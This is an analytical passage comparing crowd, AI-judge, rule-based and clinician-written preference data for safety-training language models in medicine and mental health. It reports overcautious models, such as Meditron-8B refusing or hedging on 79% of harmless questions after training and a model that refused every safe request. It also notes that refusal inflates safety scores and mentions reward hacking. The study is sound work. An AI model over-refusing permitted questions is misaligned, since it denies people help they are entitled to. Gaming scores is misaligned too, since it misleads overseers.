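The last remedy is to score safety separately from preference. Elhassan and colleagues reversed the label whenever a clinician had preferred an answer but scored it lower on harmlessness or accuracy. This would change at most about 6% of the pairs in their data and leave the ties untouched. A developer who wants a safety dataset should probably remove the ties too, or at least keep them separate, because a model mostly learns style from them.

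For written pairs, the reviewer could score both answers for safety during a blind review, which would take a few more minutes. But harm was among the factors on which Jafari's psychiatrists agreed least, so a single reviewer's safety score may be no more reliable than a preference. Scoring specific behaviour, such as whether the answer establishes the strength of the medicine, is better where the policy allows it.

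## How crowd workers, AI judges and written rules compare

If clinicians agree best when they check for specific behaviour, a language model might be able to do the checking for less than a cent per answer. Developers have been trying this and other cheap substitutes for human labels since 2022, and the resulting models have often been at least as safe as those trained on human labels. But in the main comparisons, the human labels came from crowd workers or trained generalists. The results are therefore a good argument against paying those groups for labels, but a much weaker one against paying experts such as pharmacists.

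### AI labels against human labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first project to train a model with AI feedback. Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so nobody could tell how well either would have worked alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the missing comparison at Google. (The first abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the second for the same thing with human feedback.)

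"RLAIF vs. RLHF" used public datasets in which people had already compared pairs of answers. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model of the time, labeled pairs from the same data. One reward model was trained on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and each was then used to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters compared the answers from these copies with the small model's answers before this training.

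The source of the labels made no measurable difference on two of the three tasks. Raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. AI feedback did clearly better on the third task, harmless conversation. Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model. After adjusting for answer length, the figures were 91% for AI feedback and 78% for human feedback.

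The AI judge had agreed with the human labels on harmlessness only about 72% of the time, so the safer model was trained on labels that often differed from human ones. One likely reason is that the human labels were noisy. Lee and colleagues also found that many answers in this task were equally safe, which makes it hard to pick the safer of two. Another possibility is that the AI-feedback model refused more often. The raters marked answers only as harmful or harmless, so an unhelpful refusal could still be rated harmless.

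The harms in this task were also fairly easy to recognise. The two examples in the judge's instructions were questions about how to embezzle money and how to put ransomware on someone's computer. A layperson can see what is wrong with a helpful answer to either, but would find the mistake in "Give her 10 ml" much harder to spot. Lee and colleagues say that in areas such as medicine and law, experts trained to apply strict policies should be the gold standard.

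Their cost estimates don't include those experts. The $0.06 for an AI label assumes two readings of about 830 tokens each, plus a short explanation, at GPT-4's 2023 prices (although PaLM 2 did the labelling). The $0.67 for a human label assumes 304 words at the rate of Google's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. Neither figure includes the cost of training the annotators or setting up the model. The $17 label from a pharmacist would cost about 25 times as much as the $0.67 human label.

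These experiments are old, and their judges were weak by current standards. Lee and colleagues found that AI judges' agreement with people on summaries rose from 63% for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 78% for the largest, so today's models would probably do better. The VERA-MH study suggests that today's models can also work as judges in a clinical area, at least when they have a detailed form to fill in, but someone has to write that form.

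### Written rules with an AI grader

An instruction such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced such instructions with short statements that a model could mark as true or false.

They argue for this partly because vague instructions also cause problems for human labellers. Some of their annotators, when ranking replies about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Where instructions don't cover a case, annotators rely on their own views, and the trained model may become too cautious or lecture users. Fixing this or changing the safety policy often means collecting new labels.

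The method starts from a policy that sorts requests into types and specifies how the model should respond to each. The example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The model should refuse some requests with a brief apology. It should reply more gently to others, such as a message from someone who wants to die, acknowledging the person's feelings without providing suicide methods. It should answer the rest, including harmless requests that look dangerous.

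Mu and colleagues then broke the policy down into statements such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgemental language". For each answer, a grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities are added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only what makes answers helpful:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

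Here $r(x,y)$ is the ordinary score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\phi_i(x,y)$ is usually the grader's probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is the weight of that statement.

To find the weights, the researchers needed answers whose ranking they already knew, so they had a model write them to order. For a request that the model should refuse, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. With about 6,700 prompts and four answers to each, they chose the weights that minimised the average of

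$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

This loss is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a judgemental refusal 1.2 and a polite one 0.8. Without any rules, the judgemental refusal leads by 0.4 and the loss is 1.4. Suppose the statement about judgemental language has a weight of −2, and the grader gives it a 90% probability of being true of the judgemental refusal and 5% of the polite one. Multiplying the weight by each probability and adding the result to the original scores gives totals of −0.6 and 0.7. The polite refusal now leads by 1.3, so the loss is zero.

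Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes. When the policy changes, the developer edits the statements, checks the grader and trains the model again, but doesn't have to collect thousands of new labels. The only human labels were for 518 answers, which the researchers marked themselves to test and improve the grader's instructions. The choice of grader matters, because the largest one marked 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, which is worse than guessing.

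### What the rules were compared with

The people who supplied the human data for comparison knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for several months, which makes them a stronger baseline than crowd workers. For each prompt, they generated four answers with a model, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer, which they could copy or write themselves. But Mu and colleagues do not describe them as clinicians or lawyers, so the experiment compares rules with trained generalists.

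| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns, $a$ and $b$, as $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only when both are high. Mu and colleagues conclude that the rules gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, and the rules did have the highest F1.

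But F1 is a poor measure for safety-critical tasks, because it treats an unsafe answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. The model trained on human data produced no unsafe answers, yet it scored lower than the model in the first row, which had seen no safety data. If we count one unsafe answer as equal to about 4.5 unnecessary refusals, the human data and the rules perform equally well, and if we count it as worse than that, the human data performs better. Most people would consider a reply that helps someone overdose much worse than 4.5 unnecessary refusals.

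The advantage also nearly disappears on public prompts. With human data, the model responded safely to 99.8% of a set of unsafe requests and answered 95.5% of a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With rules, the figures were 96.0% and 99.5%. Combined in the same way, these give 97.6 for the human data and 97.7 for the rules.

The annotators may not have been to blame for the excessive refusals. In a first attempt, the model trained on their data refused every safe request in the test, which Mu and colleagues traced to the mix of examples. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. To make the data usable, they had to replace one of the weaker answers to every safe prompt with a stock refusal, even though safety data made up only about 1% of the training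 set.

Pharmacists could easily cause the same problem. If they write excellent answers and pair them only with dangerous ones, nothing in the data teaches the model that "I cannot give medical advice" is a bad reply to a parent with a simple question. Including pairs in which that refusal is the rejected answer would fix this, and it would add almost nothing to the cost because anyone can write the refusal.

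Rules can also correct human data without replacing it. In a smaller model, adding rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut unnecessary refusals by 16 percentage points. A developer who already has expert labels could try this before paying for new ones.

The rules did worst on conversations about self-harm, where a clinician could contribute most. With the default settings, the gentler refusals in these conversations had poor style, which improved only when the researchers used more self-harm prompts in training. "Good style" meant that the reply followed the policy. Members of the same team rated the answers, and the automated tests used the same statements as the training. Nobody checked whether the replies would help a suicidal person. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had brought in clinicians to work on these conversations.

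Mu and colleagues assume someone has already settled the policy, and they acknowledge that the method is harder to use when good answers are difficult to describe in explicit rules. For the paracetamol question, someone who knows that the medicine's strength matters would still have to add a statement about it to the list.

### Pairs that models write and check

Other developers have tried to remove people from the process almost completely. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) starts with a bad answer and uses a model to write a prompt that could have led to it. Models also choose which prompts to keep and write the better answers.

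The researchers collected harmful text from existing datasets and websites, including hate speech, sexual stories, tips for illegal activity and posts about self-harm. They used each text as a rejected answer. A LLaMA model, trained on ChatGPT conversations in reverse, wrote a prompt that might have led to each text, and the researchers kept only the prompts that GPT-4 judged unsafe to answer. GPT-4 then wrote the chosen answers and checked its own work. This produced 10,254 pairs. One of the researchers read 200 of them and found 96% valid.

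Shi and colleagues tested the pairs by using them to train Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, with DPO. They compared the resulting model with two versions of Alpaca trained on human-labelled safety data, one on BeaverTails and one on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe on prompts from each of the three datasets.

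| Safety training | Anthropic prompts | BeaverTails prompts | Safer-Instruct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 53.0% | 17.7% |
| Anthropic, human labels | 86.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| BeaverTails, human labels | 96.3% | 87.7% | 25.7% |
| Safer-Instruct, answers by GPT-4 | 94.7% | 90.0% | 73.0% |
| Safer-Instruct, one stock refusal | 94.7% | 93.7% | 96.7% |

On average, the synthetic pairs with GPT-4's answers beat BeaverTails by 16 points, 85.9% to 69.9%. But nearly all of that lead comes from the last column, where the test prompts came from the same process as the training data. On the other two sets, the synthetic pairs average 92.4% and BeaverTails 92.0%. With Claude 3 as the judge, BeaverTails is slightly ahead. The synthetic pairs therefore seem to have done about as well as crowd labels, which is still impressive for data that needed almost no human work.

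Shi and colleagues got their best results by using the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," as the chosen answer to every unsafe prompt. Bilibili abandoned this kind of stock refusal because its model began to refuse too much. Shi and colleagues guarded against that by making half of the training pairs about ordinary requests, with a refusal as the rejected answer. The model's score on a general conversation test didn't fall, but they did not test how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

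This is hard to accept as the best answer for self-harm, a category that makes up about a quarter of the pairs and includes messages from people who intend to hurt themselves. GPT-4 can count a one-line refusal to such a person as safe, but a psychiatrist might well call it dangerous, since one of the three in Jafari's study worried about this kind of cold reply. Some of the rejected answers were also posts from Reddit forums for people who are suicidal or depressed, and a model can learn little from these about the mistakes chatbots make when replying to such people.

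GPT-4 was better at judging safety than at writing safe answers. It had flagged every Safer-Instruct prompt as unsafe to answer, but when it answered the test prompts, it rated only 59.7% of its own answers safe. This supports the idea that a model can usefully label answers to questions it would answer badly itself.

But it can only do so for dangers it recognises. The filters removed 72% of the self-harm prompts. Many of these were presumably harmless, but the filters would also have removed a message whose danger only a clinician would notice. They would probably have removed the paracetamol question too, because it is safe to answer if the answer is right.

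### People and models labelling together

A less drastic option is to have people and a model label the same data. In *PKU-SAFERLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) at Peking University used this approach to build a dataset of about 265,000 answers with safety labels and 166,800 preference pairs. Models wrote all of the answers and most of the prompts. The human labels came from 28 full-time crowd workers who had experience annotating text for commercial language models and earned about $8 to $9 an hour. One hour of a pharmacist's time at $125 would pay for at least 13 hours of theirs.

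Ji and colleagues report that joint labelling produced more consistent labels than those in BeaverTails, their earlier human-labelled dataset. Models trained on the new data also improved more. A model based on Llama 2 beat its original version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons after training on the new data, against 63.8% after training on BeaverTails. For a model based on Llama 3, the figures were 92.5% and 77.1%. However, the new dataset also had more varied prompts and fewer garbled answers, so we can't tell how much of the extra improvement came from the labelling.

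The annotators also labelled harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and gave a single overall preference for comparison. This choice may matter more to a developer with experts. Separate labels led to better harmlessness results for both models (94.0% against 88.6%, and 92.5% against 86.8%). The training method differed too, because separate labels allow a developer to train a model to be helpful within a safety limit. The results fit with evidence that clinicians' overall preferences often don't indicate which response is safer.

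The labels are still not much use to a pharmacist. Ji and colleagues divided harm into 19 categories and three levels, and reserved the highest level for harm to whole groups. The death of one person counts as moderate. That is reasonable for separating terrorism from insults, but it would put a fatal overdose on the same level as a business using software without a licence. They say that medical, legal and financial uses need further labels, and that experts should help to refine and expand the dataset.

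### What one project left to the AI judge in 2026

A developer may now trust an AI judge to assess the general quality of its training data but may prefer not to use one for safety, as with LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the answers and reasoning for most of the SFT data. After a program removed answers in the wrong format, the same model scored the rest from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, but not on safety. Only answers with full marks on all five criteria stayed in the data.

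Liu and colleagues kept the original answers to the 1,462 prompts from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset, and had the model write only the reasoning that leads up to them. The final dataset contains 202 of these examples with a low level of reasoning, 1,230 with a medium level and 30 with a high level. These add up to 1,462, so they seem to have kept every original answer. In mathematics, by contrast, they used the model to turn 2,243 handwritten problems into about 150,000.

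This is one team's choice, not an experiment, so it doesn't prove that the original safety answers were better. But the division of labour is sensible, because wrong solutions to mathematics problems are fairly easy to detect and a few undetected ones do little damage.

Liu and colleagues also point out that AI data can come with legal restrictions, which the price per label doesn't reflect. They refused to use OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama to make training data, because the terms of use restrict what developers may do with the outputs or with models trained on them. OpenAI's terms, for example, limit the use of outputs to develop competing models. A company that sells its own chatbot may therefore be unable to use the best available judge, but it can buy the rights to an answer written by a pharmacist.

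### Mistakes that more labels do not correct

Cheap labels can work well when their mistakes are random. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 72% of the time, and its mistakes follow no pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on enough of these labels learns to score the better answer higher by $\ln(0.72/0.28)$, or 0.94. It will then rank the two correctly almost every time, even though 28% of the labels were wrong. This could also help explain how Lee's AI judge produced a safer model than the human labels did. Crowd workers make many mistakes, and a slightly more consistent judge can produce better labels without any extra knowledge.

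An expert is useful for a different kind of mistake. Suppose the judge prefers "Give her 10 ml" to the careful answer nine times in ten because the guess is short and confident. The reward model then learns to score the careful answer 2.2 lower than the guess, since $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. Buying ten times as many labels from the same judge would only make the estimate of this wrong difference more precise.

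Averaging several judgments from the same AI judge may not help either. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write 16 explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting preferences, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much the explanations were allowed to vary. A judge from another company is a better check. Shi and colleagues used Claude 3 alongside GPT-4, and the two largely agreed, but models trained on much of the same text may well miss the same dangers.

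The problem is worse when one model does several jobs. In Safer-Instruct, GPT-4 chose the prompts, wrote the answers, approved them and then graded the trained model. If GPT-4 treats children's paracetamol as coming in only one strength, when it comes in two, the mistake passes every check. Safety training can also affect how well a model judges. Mu and colleagues chose a model trained only to be helpful as their grader because it was more precise at spotting forbidden content.

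A developer may also miss such a mistake when looking at the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose dose questions make up 1% of a dataset, and the judge is right about 10% of them and 90% of everything else. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, only 0.8 percentage points lower than if it judged dose questions as well as the rest. To notice the difference, the developer has to test the dose questions separately, against labels from someone who knows the right answers.

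## What expert data has achieved in medicine and mental health

Several projects have reported large improvements after clinicians helped to train or test a model. In most of them, clinicians rated, labelled or edited answers that models had written. OpenAI paid clinicians to write answers, but it changed so much else at the same time that nobody can tell what those answers contributed. The smaller trials show more about how this kind of training goes wrong. In one, a medical model's safety score rose by 42%, but the model stopped giving straight answers to most harmless questions.

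### OpenAI's clinicians

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, drawn from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some of them wrote ideal responses, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it used these in preference pairs, in supervised fine-tuning or only as a reference.

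OpenAI measured the results in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult prompts, comparing the new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Automated graders scored the new version and the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. OpenAI also estimated how responses in real traffic had changed since August.

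| Area | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Responses that met OpenAI's standard, August and October, by automated graders | Fall in substandard responses in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50% and 97% | about 80% |

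The clinicians' figures may understate the improvement, because random rating mistakes make two models look more alike than they are. If each clinician is right 85% of the time, as estimated earlier from their 71–77% agreement, and the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%. A 75% reduction would therefore look like a 49% reduction.

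However, these results don't show how much the expert writing helped. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, had outside experts review them, retrained the model and changed the product. It published no results for a model trained without the clinicians' answers. The clinicians' comparison is especially hard to interpret because it includes every difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, most of which had nothing to do with this project.

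OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives automated scores for both versions of GPT-5 on nine kinds of content that the mental health work didn't target, such as hate speech and personal data. These serve as a rough control group. Scores rose for eight of the nine, with a median change of 5.3 percentage points. Scores on two older self-harm tests rose by 5.9 and 8.5 points, which is not much more. The difference is clearer in the failure rates, which fell by 47% and 44% on the self-harm tests, against a median of 26% for the other nine. So the mental health work probably helped, but some of the improvement seems to have come from whatever made the model safer in general.

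The largest gains, from 27% to 92% and from 50% to 97%, are on new tests that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. Such tests favour a new model. If two models each fail independently on 10% of prompts, the first will score 0% and the second about 90% on a test containing only the first model's failures, although neither is better overall. OpenAI warns that the tests are deliberately difficult and that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

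The evaluation also wasn't independent. OpenAI defined good behaviour, trained the model to follow that definition and ran the automated tests of whether it did. The clinicians who rated the responses belonged to the network that had helped with the project, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them had written answers used to train the model they rated.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different role for clinicians. The company had introduced "safety summaries", short notes in which a model records earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them later. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create these notes, how much of the earlier conversation matters and for how long. OpenAI also consulted mental health experts when updating its policies and training, but it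 doesn't mention asking them to write answers.

In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in long conversations about harming others. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% and 52% respectively.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or explain whether these are percentages or percentage points. Either way, a 50% improvement means the earlier version failed at least a third of the tests. Yet in October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in a different set of difficult long conversations. A high score on one set of crisis conversations evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even when the same company designs both.

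### Doctors' labels for simple decisions

Academic trials are much smaller, but they describe their data in far more detail. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO improves on SFT alone in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four kinds of task, first with SFT and then with DPO on the same examples.

| Task | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Training examples |
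|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a urinary infection from a similar finding | Doctor's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 300 |
| Sort patients' messages by urgency and by who should reply | One doctor's decision | The other option | 1,300 |
| Answer medical exam questions | Official answer | A random wrong option | 4,095 |
| Summarise hospital notes | Written by GPT-4 | Written by Llama 2 | 4,500 |

GPT-4 wrote the infection cases and three doctors edited them. Doctors also graded the exam answers, but none of these doctors wrote the kind of answer a patient would read. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the models' summaries, so those scores partly measure how much the models had learned to write like GPT-4.

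| Measure | Llama 3: before, after SFT, after DPO | Mistral: before, after SFT, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Urgency (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
| Exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries (out of 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |

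(For Mistral's choice of who should reply, the abstract gives 0.52 after SFT and the results section 0.58.)

SFT was enough for the infection task, which has a clear rule. DPO helped more with tasks that need judgement, and Savage and colleagues think this is because contrasting examples teach a model more complex patterns. But DPO used no more information from the doctor than SFT did, because when there are only two options, labelling the right one also identifies the wrong one. The improvement therefore came from the training method, and a developer could get it without paying an expert for more work.

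The message-sorting result is encouraging for anyone with a small budget. One doctor read 2,400 messages, and the resulting labels made Llama 3 much better at both decisions. If each message took a minute, the work took 40 hours and would cost $5,000 at $125 an hour, about the price of 27 expert-written pairs.

But the same doctor labelled the test messages, so the scores measure agreement with one person. Savage and colleagues also left out messages that were ambiguous or needed no reply, leaving only 1,800. A safety-critical system has to handle ambiguous messages, such as one from a patient with chest pain. DPO improved one model's judgement of urgency, the decision that matters most for safety, and slightly worsened the other's.

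### Infertility care, where accuracy and preference parted

Doctors record thousands of decisions in their ordinary work, and a hospital can train a model on these without paying for new ones. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. They trained it to read a patient's details, explain its reasoning and recommend a diagnosis and treatment.

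Doctors supplied only part of each target answer. The diagnosis, treatment and hormone dose came from the records, but a language model wrote the reasoning because writing thousands of explanations by hand would have cost too much. The model imitated reasoning that two senior physicians had prepared for six example cases.

After SFT, the researchers selected 1,678 cases, with extra weight on rare and confusing ones, and used 80% of them for further training. For DPO, they paired each target answer, as the chosen one, with the SFT model's own answer, as the rejected one. The share of answers that included at least one correct diagnosis then fell from 87% to 41%, and the share that included every correct diagnosis fell from 16% to 5%, although the treatment decisions hardly changed.

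Liu and colleagues blame the length of the answers, since most of the text in each pair was identical and diluted the differences that mattered. Their choice of pairs may also have contributed. In 300 of the selected cases, the SFT model had already chosen the right treatment and hormone protocol, but they still used its answers as the rejected ones in DPO. Wang and colleagues' safety experiments had the same flaw.

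The other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same case and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Here the score depended on four decisions:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

Each part is 1 if the decision matches the record and 0 if it doesn't, except that a hormone dose counts as correct if it is within 25 units of the recorded dose and earns half credit if it is within 50. An answer with the right type of infertility, the right treatment, the wrong protocol and a dose 40 units off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The quality of the explanation doesn't affect the score.

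GRPO raised average accuracy slightly, from 76.7% to 77.1%. Physicians with experience in reproductive medicine then compared three answers to each of 100 cases without knowing their sources. They picked the SFT model's answer as the best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the original doctors' decisions 22.7%. They also scored the SFT model slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and treatment feasibility (4.21 against 4.09). But they found irrelevant or invented information more often in its answers (18.6% against 15.0%).

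Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, in which a model becomes more accurate and clinicians trust it less. The difference in accuracy is less than half a percentage point, so it would be fairer to call the model no more accurate. More interestingly, the physicians preferred one of the models' answers to the recorded decision in 77% of comparisons. If they were right, the records are a poor standard of accuracy, and GRPO was training the model to match inferior decisions. Otherwise, the physicians were judging something else, perhaps how well each answer was explained. Following patients to see which treatments worked would help to settle this, but the study compared only decisions.

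### When a professional's answer is not the better one

Developers who train on expert-written pairs assume that the professional's answer is the better one. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that therapists rated language models' answers higher than answers written by other therapists. Automatically marking the therapist's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected would therefore often train a model against therapists' preferences. Still, only about a quarter of the therapists who gave the ratings would recommend such models to patients for general mental health information, so they evidently didn't take a good written answer as proof of a safe service.

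*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) reverses the usual order, using doctors' original replies as the rejected answers and more soothing rewrites as the chosen ones. This makes sense if the doctors were correct but curt. It is also risky, because if the rewriting introduced a small medical error, the model would be trained to prefer the version with the error. A doctor could check a rewrite for such errors in much less time than it takes to write a reply.

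### A safety score that rewards refusal

Developers can also train a medical model for safety without answers from clinicians. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) used CARES, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical prompts that range from harmless to highly harmful. They combined DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs.

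In their first experiment, each of four small models answered the prompts and then judged its own answers. DPO also needed a second answer to each prompt, so the researchers had the original model write one that behaved differently, such as refusing where the first answer had complied. They discarded any that didn't behave as instructed. To save money, they used GPT-4o-mini instead of human experts to grade the results. They compared its grades with their own labels for 200 answers and found good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81).

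Meditron-8B, a model with extra medical training, changed the most. After one round, its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless questions it refused or answered only cautiously rose from 17% to 79%. The other three models changed much less, and their safety scores rose by between 0.04 and 0.08.

A model can easily raise its safety score by refusing. It gets full credit for answering a harmless prompt directly and for refusing a harmful one. About three-quarters of the prompts in CARES are harmful to some degree, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.75. None of the four models scored that high before training, and only one did afterwards.

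Nghiem and colleagues have a second measure that takes unnecessary refusals into account:

$$\text{overall} = 0.6\,S + 0.4\,(1 - E)$$

In the researchers' overall measure, $S$ is the safety score and $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused or answered only cautiously. Meditron had the biggest gain in safety, but its overall score got worse, falling from 0.67 before training to 0.57 after DPO.

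A clinician could have helped most with the borderline prompts. One prompt that CARES labels as mildly harmful asks how to encourage patients to consider additional treatments in a way that fits their best interests. The question could come from a clinic that wants to sell unnecessary procedures, or from a nurse whose patient is afraid of a treatment he needs. The scoring gives no credit for a direct answer in either case. A few hours of a doctor's time on such labels might have done more good than hundreds of new answers.

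### Clinicians who trained a judge

In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians' preferences clearly improved a model that grades psychiatric interviews. This model does not talk to patients. They built simulated patients from 1,193 psychiatric records and had language models interview, diagnose and treat them. They then trained five small judges to grade these encounters, one each for empathy, interviewing, notes, diagnosis and treatment.

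Five large language models graded samples of the encounters and explained their scores. When enough of them agreed, their explanations became SFT data. Otherwise, a clinician read all five explanations and picked the best. Every explanation with the same score as the clinician's pick became a chosen answer, and the rest became rejected answers. If the scores were 3, 3, 4, 4 and 2 and the clinician picked a 3, there would be two chosen and three rejected answers, which could form six pairs.

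The researchers tested the judges on 200 ratings on which three experts had agreed. The small model matched the experts' exact score 36% of the time before training, 64% after SFT and 79% after DPO. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises larger disagreements more, rose from 0.76 to 0.88 after SFT and 0.94 after DPO.

The test included only unanimous ratings, so it provides little evidence about cases on which experts disagree. No version was trained on a language model's picks of the best explanation instead of the clinician's, so some of the improvement after SFT might have come from DPO with any reasonable labels. Crowd workers also already agreed with the experts fairly well, with a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the trained judge.

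Developers should be careful about using such judges to train a chatbot. When Yang and colleagues used them to grade human clinicians, the clinicians averaged only 1.22 out of 5 for empathy, lower than every language model tested. For diagnostic rigour, the clinicians scored 2.54 and the open model QwQ-32B scored 3.14, even though the clinicians scored 83% on identifying the patient's disorder and QwQ-32B only 26%. The judges may have learned to recognise the style of a rigorous explanation. A chatbot trained to score well with them could produce convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses.

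### Pairs from Reddit and crowd workers

*LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) shows what developers can achieve without clinicians when they train a model to help answer messages from suicidal people. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on replies from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis get support from other users. They intended the model to help volunteers write replies, not to talk to people in crisis by itself.

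SFT used 42,503 popular replies. The first round of DPO used 4,390 pairs. The chosen answers were highly rated replies, and the rejected ones were either unpopular replies or the model's own. The researchers then paid crowd workers to rate 840 responses for readability, empathy, connection, practical advice and safety. Comparing the ratings of different responses to the same post gave them another 675 pairs for a second round.

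Crowd workers rated the final model about as highly as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It scored 4.41 against 4.34 for empathy and 4.49 against 4.59 for safety, and neither difference was statistically significant. The original Reddit replies scored 2.95 for safety, so text from people with relevant experience isn't necessarily good training material.

The 675 pairs seem to have improved the model's practical advice but not its safety. After the second round, its gap behind GPT-5-nano on practical advice shrank from 0.35 points to 0.08, while its gap on safety grew from 0.05 to 0.10. Its replies also grew from an average of 239 words to 331, compared with 155 for GPT-5-nano, so some of the gain may come from a preference for longer replies.

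On a separate test of 100 counselling questions, graded by GPT-4.1, the model did better than GPT-4 overall but gave unsolicited medical advice more often, at a rate of 0.10 compared with 0.01. A crowd worker could easily see such advice as helpful, whereas a psychiatrist might worry about a reply that tells a suicidal stranger to change their medication. Kim and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders, and they recommend adding expert review. At about $17 each, expert labels for 675 pairs would cost around $11,500, compared with about $126,000 to have experts write the same number of pairs.

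Written professional standards may be a middle course. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) introduces 36,000 preference pairs and a set of principles for judging therapists' replies. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model generally gave better replies than GPT-4o in the cases its developers examined. The developers say they still have to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without improving.

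### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares clinician-written pairs with AI-written pairs by training the same model on each. Searches of arXiv, where most research in this field first appears, found no such comparison, although a medical journal may have published one.

The nearest case is a model for writing up doctors' appointments, developed mainly at the Mayo Clinic Health System. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first on AI feedback and then on physicians' feedback. The AI feedback taught it to write like Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Three physicians then chose between the model's own notes on 147 appointments and made small edits, and the researchers ran two rounds of DPO on the results.

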